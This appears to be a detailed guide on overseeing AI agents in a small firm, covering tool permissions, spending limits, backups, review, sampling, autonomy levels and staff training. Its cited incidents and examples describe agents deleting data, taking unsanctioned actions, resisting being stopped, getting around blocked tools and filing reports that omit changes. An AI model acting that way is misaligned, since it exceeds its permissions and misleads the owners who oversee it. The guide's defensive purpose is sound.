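Some controls work just as well when staff are busy or have become less careful. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the firm should make the tool unavailable to it.

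The agent should have only the tools and data its job requires, a principle called **least privilege**. If a firm fears losing a database, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, advises removing the delete action from the agent's list of tools. But he warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may be able to delete the same thing another way (Clinton, 2026, *Zero risk isn't the job*). The coffee-machine owner should block the connector's delete tool and also keep the agent out of any browser that is signed in to the customer database. For files, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a dedicated working folder.

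**Separate accounts.** Koch and Wellbrock argue that an agent in regular use should have its own identity, with limited permissions that the firm can revoke. Clinton accepts that an agent can use an employee's login while that employee is at the keyboard and accountable for the result. He thinks accountability becomes unclear when the agent uses a person's authority in systems that the person is not watching. A scheduled task that runs on the owner's login at 6 a.m. has this problem. An extra user account in the accounting software may add a monthly fee, but it can keep payroll out of the agent's reach and lets the owner see which changes the agent made. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Koch and Wellbrock cite, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

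**Spending and sending limits.** IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the HR director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the director's limits. A small firm can get a simpler spending limit from its bank or card issuer. If the coffee-machine agent had ordered its water filters with a card limited to $300, the issuer would have declined the $1,920 order. Similarly, an agent limited to ten emails a day could not send an offer to 40 customers. If the firm's email service has no suitable cap, the owner can block the agent from sending email altogether.

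Clinton calls it "an excellent default" to let an agent that handles email and reads web search results create drafts but not send them outside the company without review. A draft is safer than a permission prompt because nothing is waiting for the owner to click "approve". If the owner is ill on Monday, any reminders the agent has written stay in the drafts folder.

**Backups the agent cannot reach.** ITPro's *NCSC launches new cyber guidance for SMBs as threats continue to rise* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises small businesses to keep their own copy of essential data and not to rely on a cloud service's temporary copies of deleted files. A copy offers little protection if it is in a folder the agent can open. The firm could export its accounts and customer list each week to storage with a different login, and practise restoring them. PocketOS had to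 start again from a three-month-old backup.

The firm needs a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. A small firm can usually rely on the history in its accounting software and customer database, if the agent's account cannot clear it.

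A small firm should check how it can stop the agent. In Claude Cowork, one switch in the organisation settings disconnects every user's connectors, including in sessions already running. A sole trader may need to stop the task, pause its schedule and disconnect each service separately. The owner should try stopping the agent from a phone, because Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw from hers.

IMDA also advises firms to test such restrictions by attempting actions that should be blocked. To avoid involving customers, the coffee-machine owner could tell the agent to email the owner's own address, merge two made-up contacts and delete a third. If any of these actions succeeds, a setting is wrong.

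### Checks that need a person

The firm needs a person who knows the customers to decide whether the gym should get a reminder, because technical limits cannot determine that. How the firm presents the question affects how well that person can answer.

The agent's plan is usually the best thing for an owner to approve, because the owner can judge it before the agent acts. IMDA notes that letting people edit a plan may be more productive than only letting them accept or reject it. The coffee-machine owner could cross out the reminder to the gym, write "phone" next to the hotel's, and approve the other two together.

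*Batch review* means checking a group of related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its proposed changes side by side. Four reminders in one table, each with the amount, days overdue, last payment and last email, are easier to compare than four separate prompts. A batch can also reveal a problem of scale, such as a list of 41 contacts when the owner expected five. Very large batches are less useful, because few people read 200 rows carefully.

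For low-risk work, the firm can check a sample afterwards. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, did this with its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports that this cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000, but the case study doesn't include an error rate.

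Sampling usually catches repeated errors but often misses rare ones. If 5% of an agent's changes are wrong and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 64%. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 46%. The reviewer, not the agent, should choose the sample and compare each change with the original invoice or email.

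Payments justify a check by a second person. If two people each notice 60% of errors and judge independently, together they catch 84%. They catch fewer if the second person sees that the first has approved the payment and assumes it is correct. One person could prepare the payment, and the other could check the bank details against an older invoice or phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. A sole owner might ask a bookkeeper to make the second check when a payment is large or the bank details are new.

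Reviewers also need time, clear criteria, access to the evidence and the authority to say no. Koch and Wellbrock warn that without these a reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". An office assistant who has 30 seconds to approve the owner's payment run is in that position.

### The coffee-machine firm's controls

The table applies these controls to the firm that asked its agent to chase everyone overdue and tidy the customer list. It also includes orders, offers and payments that the same agent might handle. Losing a customer who pays $120 a month in rental costs the firm $1,440 a year. The minutes are estimates for a week with four reminders.

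| Action | Worst loss | Can the firm undo it? | Control | Reviewer | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, payments and email | Private details reach an outsider | No | Read-only access; no tools that send or post | Nobody | 0 |
| Choose whom to chase | A customer, $1,440 a year | Yes, until someone sends the reminder | Agent proposes a list | Owner | 5 |
| Send reminders | A customer, $1,440 a year | No | Agent can only draft | Owner, in one batch | 6 |
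| Merge or correct contacts | Two customers' histories mixed together | Merges, often not | Merge tool blocked; agent suggests changes | Office assistant | 4 |
| Archive inactive contacts | A forgotten customer, $1,440 a year | Yes | Agent adds a label; assistant archives | Office assistant | 2 |
| Order supplies | $300 | Sometimes | Separate card with a $300 limit | Owner | 2 |
| Offer discounts or free months | $4,680 | Only with an embarrassing correction | Sending blocked | Owner writes any offer | 0 |
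| Pay bills or make refunds | The bank balance | Rarely | Payment and refund tools blocked | Two people, in the bank's own app | 5 |
| Delete records | The customer list | Only from a backup | Delete tools blocked; weekly backup under another login | Owner checks that the backup ran | 2 |
| Report on finished work | An error that nobody finds | Depends on the error | History that the agent cannot edit | Owner compares it with the report | 4 |

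The checks take 30 minutes a week in total, about 19 of which fall to the owner alone. Checking for the largest losses takes little of that time because settings guard against most of them. For example, nobody has to watch for deletions that the agent can't make.

The formula narrowly supports reviewing the reminders. If 1% of reminders are wrong and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, checking a reminder that could lose a $1,440 customer prevents an average loss of $1.96, or $7.83 for all four. Reviewing the list and the drafts takes 11 minutes, which costs $5.50. Most customers would forgive one mistaken reminder, so $1,440 overstates the usual loss, but an owner who knows the customers should notice far more than 13.6% of the errors.

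### When a task can move up a level

Koch and Wellbrock propose that a firm should give an agent more autonomy only when the controls on it become stronger. Before an agent moves from drafting to using tools, for example, the firm should tighten its permissions. Before the agent handles standard cases alone, the firm should have monitoring, sampling and a way to reverse mistakes.

Their 90-day plan includes 25 days in *shadow mode*, in which the agent does the work alongside the staff but no one acts on its output. For the coffee-machine firm, that means comparing the agent's list with the owner's on a few Mondays. The next 15 days are a live trial in which a person approves even the standard cases.

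A small firm has trouble collecting enough evidence this way. Twenty-five days include only three or four Mondays, which gives about 15 reminders. Under the illustrative values, checking a reminder stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.5%. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the firm would need nearly 600 correct reminders in a row to show that the rate is that low. At four a week, that would take almost three years, and any error the owner missed would count as a success.

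Reminders should therefore probably stay at Level 3. Tasks with small, reversible losses are better suited to Level 4, because the firm can learn from mistakes without much harm. Once the assistant has checked 60 "inactive" labels and found no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. The agent could then archive those contacts itself, while the assistant checks a sample of ten a month.

A firm could write conditions like these into the charter. A task moves up when all of them hold:

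- The agent has done it in shadow mode with no serious error.
- The firm can undo a mistake, and someone has tried.
- A setting enforces the new limit.
- A named person has time to sample the work.

It moves back down if any of these happens:

- A mistake reaches a customer, a supplier or the bank.
- The supplier changes the model, the connector or the default approval setting.
- The owner adds a tool or a data source, or rewrites the instructions.
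- The agent gets around a block, or its report does not match the records.
- Nobody has sampled the work for a month.

A new model deserves a fresh trial even if everyone expects it to be better. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an internal agent that handles technical emergencies from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, with the same tools, permissions and instructions. Clinton reports that the agent then, for the first time, found the cause of a fault while no human was present and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing controls held. Clinton advises setting limits according to what the agent can reach, not what today's model seems able to do.

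The *override rate*, the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or change, can also mislead owners. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a very low rate can mean either that the agent does excellent work or that people trust it too much. If the owner has sent every draft unchanged for three months, a colleague could check ten of them to find out which.

### What official guidance asks of a firm of five

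Governments have published a lot of advice on agents, but little of it is for firms this small. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance that recommends giving agents only the access they need, increasing their autonomy gradually, and requiring human approval where an error would be serious. The Directorate's website labels the guidance as written for large organisations, infrastructure and government (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

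Singapore's framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, including agents it buys from others. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. It is voluntary, according to the law firm Bird & Bird (2026), but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

In Britain, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. It said formal guidance would replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* lists the advice's main points, including asking how much autonomy a system needs and being able to "pull the plug". DIGIT reports that the advice is primarily for organisations that build environments for agents to run in.

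Australia and New Zealand have a joint guide to AI for small businesses, with a checklist. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre lists the three main risks in the guide as data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses at suppliers. The guide covers AI tools in general, so an owner can use it when choosing a product but will need other advice on approving an agent's actions.

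NIST, the US standards institute, has a Generative AI Profile that extends its general framework for managing AI risk. Koch and Wellbrock cite the July 2024 edition, which came out before OpenAI released Operator. It can help an owner think about risks, but it predates the settings in today's office agents.

| Guidance | What a firm of five could do | What it probably could not do |
|---|---|---|
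| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Start with low-risk tasks, limit access, require approval for deletions | Give each agent a cryptographic identity, stage mock attacks, monitor continuously |
| IMDA, Singapore | Rank actions by harm and reversibility, approve sends and payments, test the blocks | Run a central identity system, analyse reviewers' response times |
| NCSC interim advice, Britain | Question how much autonomy a job needs, keep logs, practise a shutdown | Build its own sandbox |
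| Small-business guide, Australia and New Zealand | Work through the checklist before buying | Get detailed rules for agents from it |
| NIST profile, US | List the main risks | Run a formal risk-management programme |

Singapore's framework is the most useful of these for a small firm, because an owner can apply its tests of harm and reversibility without special equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that reads customers' email, along with much of what Anthropic sells to small firms. The advice is sensible for an owner's first month of using agents. After that, the firm could let an agent read sensitive material if the agent cannot send anything out.

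The joint guidance also advises that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In Claude Cowork, an owner can do this by setting the few dangerous tools to "Always ask" or "Blocked".

### Whether the checks use up the time saved

The main argument against all this is that small firms buy agents to save time, and careful checking can take as long as the work. To verify a payment reminder, the owner has to look at the invoice, the payments and the customer's emails, which is most of the job. Koch and Wellbrock call the hidden work of correcting agents "botsitting". They also cite research on industrial companies that had built advanced agents but failed to deploy them because they could verify the output only by asking people.

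The coffee-machine firm shows how small the gain can be. Suppose that chasing four customers by hand takes 45 minutes a week. With the agent, the owner spends 15 minutes checking the list, the drafts and the final report, which saves 30 minutes. If writing the charter and changing the settings took ten hours, the firm needs 20 weeks to recover that time. If the owner also spends 30 minutes a week rewriting drafts, the agent saves no time and the firm never recovers the ten hours.

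Several of the controls add almost no work or expense after the first day. Blocking the delete tool and limiting the card to $300 take no weekly time, and the firm should have a second person for payments and an independent backup even without an agent. Checking time also need not grow in proportion to the work. With 40 overdue customers instead of four, the owner could review the disputed, large and unusual bills individually and sample the rest, while the agent would save roughly ten times as much time on searching and drafting.

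The objection is strongest for jobs that are rare, delicate or different every time. An owner who writes two difficult letters a year to the firm's biggest customer gains little from an agent that needs a charter and a shadow trial. For regular work, the owner can check whether the agent saves time by timing the job at Level 0 and again after two months with the agent, including every correction. If the total has not fallen, the firm can drop back to Level 2, where the agent produces a ranked list of late payers and the owner writes the four emails.

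## What owners and staff need to learn

People seem to need to know the job more than they need to know software to direct an agent well. The largest study of this is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions reached what Anthropic calls *verified success* 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user appeared to be intermediate or better. Occupation mattered less, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

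### Knowing the work

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who had never programmed in Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce. A transcript counted as a verified success only if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation.

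Expertise may not have caused the success. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group, but the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run a test looks more expert and also produces the evidence that counts as success. A session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice, because Claude has more to correct. The gap is narrower on a looser measure that needs no firm evidence, with 77% of novice sessions achieving at least partial success, compared with 91% to 92% of the rest.

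Novices were also more likely to give up when a session ran into trouble, with 19% abandoning it without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so an owner doesn't need to master a subject before giving an agent work in it. But an owner's expertise varies by task. The coffee-machine owner knows which customers pay late and why, but may know little about sales tax. The owner should start the agent on invoices, where mistakes are easier to spot, and leave the tax return to an accountant.

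*The verification divide*, a summary of a randomised trial with small-business owners in Kenya, reports that owners who were already doing well increased revenue and profit by about 15% after receiving an AI adviser, while struggling owners did about 10% worse. It attributes the difference to whether people can catch the AI's errors. That is plausible, but strong and weak businesses differ in many other ways, and this AI only gave advice rather than operating software.

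Even experts follow bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. So even an owner who knows the customers well needs a routine for checking the agent's work.

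### Six skills

The table lists the skills a person needs before an agent works in the firm's accounts, and a way to check that they have each one.

| Skill | At the coffee-machine firm | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| State the scope and the exceptions | "Draft reminders for bills more than 15 days late. Leave out disputes and the hotel." | A colleague could do the job from the instruction without asking anything |
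| Know the correct result | The owner expects two or three reminders, so a list of nine looks wrong | The owner can write down the expected result before opening the agent's |
| Read a plan | The assistant asks what "tidy" will change, and in how many records | The assistant can point to every step that changes something |
| Check the account itself | The owner opens the sent folder and the customer database's history | The owner finds the 41 archived contacts that the agent's report left out |
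| Set permissions | The owner blocks the tools that send, merge and delete | The agent fails when told to try each one on made-up records |
| Stop and recover | The assistant pauses the schedule and restores last week's customer list | The assistant can do both while the owner is away |

Writing prompts is only one of the skills owners and staff need, though many people think of it as the whole of AI training. Koch and Wellbrock list "prompt-only training" among the common mistakes in introducing agents, because it leaves out verification, judgement about data and responsibility for the process.

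Checking the account itself is probably the easiest skill to neglect, because the agent's report is already on the screen and is usually right. An owner can make checking a habit by opening QuickBooks or the sent folder before reading the report.

### Whether training helps people catch errors

Researchers have tested whether short training changes how people deal with AI mistakes, with mixed results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later, they and a group that had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half of the researchers' suggested prompts left out important information.

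| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the analysis | 76 | 40 |
| Accepted a prompt that left out important information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they scored modestly higher on the problems. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and they left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. They also did not measure whether pupils checked facts against an outside source, which is the skill an owner most needs.

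Another school study had a worse result. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, high-school students given brief training were no better than others at rejecting ChatGPT's wrong suggestions, and they became more likely to ignore its correct ones. An office worker with this problem would reject more of the agent's good reminders and still approve bad ones.

Studies of adults are more encouraging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes brief training that made US intelligence analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. But both tasks involve judging something on a screen, and an owner often has to look for evidence elsewhere.

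An owner who always has a second AI model look for an agent's mistakes may catch more of them without getting better at finding them alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people classify news items as real or fake over a month and discuss them with an AI. Participants were more accurate with the AI's help, but MIT News reports that they got worse at detecting false news on their own.

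Naboulsi (2026) built a course, described in *Agentic Education*, in which Claude Code teaches people to use Claude Code. Learners build a real project over ten modules, and the agent is told to pause after each step until the learner replies. One module covers planning before acting, and another covers rules that block an action before it happens. Because the product changes often, the agent checks for new features and updates the lessons before the course begins. Although this course comes closest, none of these studies trained people to supervise an agent in a firm's accounts and then counted the errors they caught.

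Twenty-seven software engineers rated their own abilities before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of five, with beginners gaining the most. Their rating for correcting an agent that has gone off track, the skill closest to oversight, rose less than the average, from 3.04 to 3.67.

These ratings measure confidence, and nobody tested whether the engineers could find a mistake. Naboulsi had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from spending time with the tool. All the engineers worked for one client organisation and knew that Naboulsi had designed the course, which may have made their ratings more generous. Self-ratings are also a poor substitute for a test. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils' self-reports did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance.

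### An exercise with a planted error

Ordinary checking can teach people to trust an agent too much. In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Rowe (2026) argues that students who keep checking a good model and finding nothing wrong gradually learn that checking is pointless. The same could happen to an office assistant who approves 50 correct reminders. Planting an error gives the reviewer something to find and shows immediately whether they caught it.

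This exercise takes about 15 minutes and uses invented customers, so nothing can go wrong. The date is 7 December. The agent's instruction was to draft reminders for bills more than 15 days late and to leave out disputed bills and customers who had paid. It proposes four:

| Customer | Amount | Due date | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law office | $360 | 2 November | 35 days late, no payment found |
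| Bakery | $480 | 12 November | 25 days late, no payment found |
| Garage | $240 | 16 November | 21 days late, no payment found |
| Florist | $120 | 18 November | 19 days late, no payment found |

The reviewer also gets the firm's records, which include these entries:

- Bank statement, 30 October: $360 from the law office, reference "October invoice".
- Bank statement, 4 December: $480 from J. Marlow, no reference.
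- Email from the garage, 20 November: "Could you send me another copy of the bill?"
- Customer database: the bakery's contact is Jo Marlow, owner.

The reviewer approves or refuses each reminder and names the record that settles it.

The bakery has paid, but from the personal account of its owner, Jo Marlow. The agent probably missed the payment because it searched for the bakery's name. Every date and amount in the agent's list is correct, so the reviewer has to open the bank statement, and someone who knows Jo Marlow will find the payment faster. The other three reminders are fine. The law office's payment was for an earlier bill and came before the new one was due, and the garage asked for a copy without disputing anything. Refusing either of those reminders also counts as a mistake, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

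The exercise can also test recovery. The reviewer pretends that the bakery's reminder has gone out, then pauses the agent, checks the sent folder for other mistakes, records the payment and writes a short apology.

The person who plants the error should change it each time and sometimes plant none. A sole owner could ask a bookkeeper to prepare a few sets, or have a chatbot invent them and put the answers in a separate file. People look harder when they know they are being tested, so a good score overstates how much they catch on a busy day. With the staff's agreement, a colleague could occasionally add a draft containing an error, addressed to the firm itself, to the real weekly batch.

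### Four levels of training, one person

Koch and Wellbrock recommend four levels of training for small and medium-sized companies:

| Level | What it covers | At the coffee-machine firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI literacy, for everyone | What AI can and cannot do, data protection, checking sources | Everyone knows that the agent can invent a payment date |
| 2. Use in a particular role | Tasks such as validating invoices or reviewing replies | The assistant can check a batch of reminders |
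| 3. Supervising agents | Test cases, monitoring, reviewing output, referring problems to someone else | The owner runs the planted-error exercise |
| 4. Governance and operations | Permissions, logs, incidents, costs, changes to models and tools | The owner knows which tools are blocked and how to stop the agent |

The levels suit a company with separate IT, security and HR staff. In a firm of five, the assistant can take the first two levels and the owner all four. In a one-person firm, the owner needs all four and has no colleague to notice if one is missing.

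Sole owners also need to learn in a different order. An employee in a larger company can start with Level 1 because someone else has already set the permissions, but a sole owner makes a Level 4 decision by connecting the mailbox, often before learning anything else about agents. The safest order is to learn how to block tools and stop the agent, then practise on one familiar job with read-only access, and only then learn more ambitious uses.

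Koch and Wellbrock also argue that employees should receive training before the firm expects more output from them. This matters in a small firm, where an owner may buy an agent because everyone is already overworked. An employee who has to learn to check the agent while doing their usual work will probably skip the checks.

### Courses from suppliers

Anthropic released AI Fluency for Small Business, a free online course made with PayPal, on the same day as Claude for Small Business. PayPal (2026) justified the course by citing a survey in which 73% of small businesses said they lacked the tools or training to adopt AI. The course has nine lessons and ends with a certificate. Their videos total 54 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Free AI Fluency Course for SMBs*, a favourable review by a company that sells its own follow-up courses.

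The course teaches four skills: *delegation* (choosing which tasks to hand over), *description* (giving the AI enough context), *discernment* (judging what it produces) and *diligence* (taking responsibility for the result). Learners use a simulator that shows how a model picks its next word, turn one regular task into a written workflow, and draft an AI policy of about ten lines. The policy, a useful start for a firm with no written rules, states which data must stay out of the AI and who checks the AI's work.

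Anthropic's course page, *AI Fluency for Small Businesses*, says learners can use any chatbot, not just Anthropic's, and the curriculum includes an item called "Human in the loop". But practising with a chatbot involves judging text rather than the actions that someone overseeing an agent has to judge. According to the review, the course does not demonstrate QuickBooks or HubSpot or teach connectors. Of the six skills above, it is strongest on stating the task and judging the result. An owner could earn the certificate without ever blocking a tool or stopping an agent. The quiz has 12 questions, mostly on comprehension, so passing it is weak evidence that someone would catch a wrong reminder.

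Anthropic's free half-day workshops are more practical, with room for 100 local business leaders at each stop. They also promote the product, since attendees get a month of Claude Max, a paid plan.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have training of their own, including OpenAI Academy, Google's AI Essentials and the Copilot lessons on Microsoft Learn. Any supplier has more reason to teach customers what its product can do than how to limit it. Before choosing a course, an owner can look for four things in the outline:

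- Learners set a permission and test it.
- They look for a mistake that the teacher has planted.
- They compare an agent's report with the records.
- They stop a task that is already running.

A course with none of these may still save the firm time, but it teaches use of the product, not oversight.

### Public programmes

Public advisers don't sell agents, but some of their advice is very basic. In Britain, the Small Business Commissioner's *Delete. Automate. Delegate* reports that lack of knowledge, not cost, is the main barrier to using AI. It sensibly advises owners to start with a task that takes up their time or causes stress. It then suggests asking an AI which tool to use, but doesn't discuss how to supervise that tool. A beginner can't easily judge the AI's answer, so an owner who follows this advice should at least limit the recommended tool to read-only access during the free trial.

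In the US, Small Business Development Centers, which the federal government helps to fund, offer owners free advice. How much they can help with AI agents will depend on the adviser. An owner could bring a list of the services the agent is connected to and ask which write tools the firm needs.

The EU offers more specialised help. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists European Digital Innovation Hubs, where small firms can test technology before they invest in it. Germany also has about 100 AI instructors who give small and medium-sized firms impartial, individual support. An instructor who can look at the firm's own settings could teach skills that a video cannot. AI Campus and the appliedAI Institute for Europe offer free online courses.

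### The AI literacy duty in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required firms to address their staff's knowledge of AI since February 2025, but the EU weakened the requirement in July 2026. Firms originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual (both versions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Koch and Wellbrock's paper still describes the stricter duty, as older guides will.

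*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the old duty did not suit every firm and especially burdened smaller ones. It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.

The literacy duty applies to firms of any size, even those that only use a chatbot. It covers employees and anyone else who operates AI on the firm's behalf, such as a freelance bookkeeper who runs the firm's agent. The firm has to consider what these people already know, how it uses the AI and whom the AI affects. An employee whose agent writes to customers therefore needs different training from a colleague who uses a chatbot to shorten product descriptions. A sole trader with no staff or contractors seems to have little to do under this wording, but has just as much reason to learn.

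The Bundesnetzagentur says a firm does not need a certificate, an outside trainer, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records, because if the firm's use of AI causes harm, a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of its duty of care. If the coffee-machine firm were in the EU and its agent exposed 40 customers' addresses, a record of training would help the owner show that the firm took the duty seriously. The National Law Review reported before the amendment that supervision would begin in August 2026 and that penalties would depend on national law.

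The training record can be short. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests noting the type of training, what it covered, how long it took and who took part. For the coffee-machine firm, one entry might read: "7 December, owner and assistant, 45 minutes. Blocked the send tool and tested it. Assistant missed the bakery's payment in the planted-error exercise. Repeat in January with bank statements."
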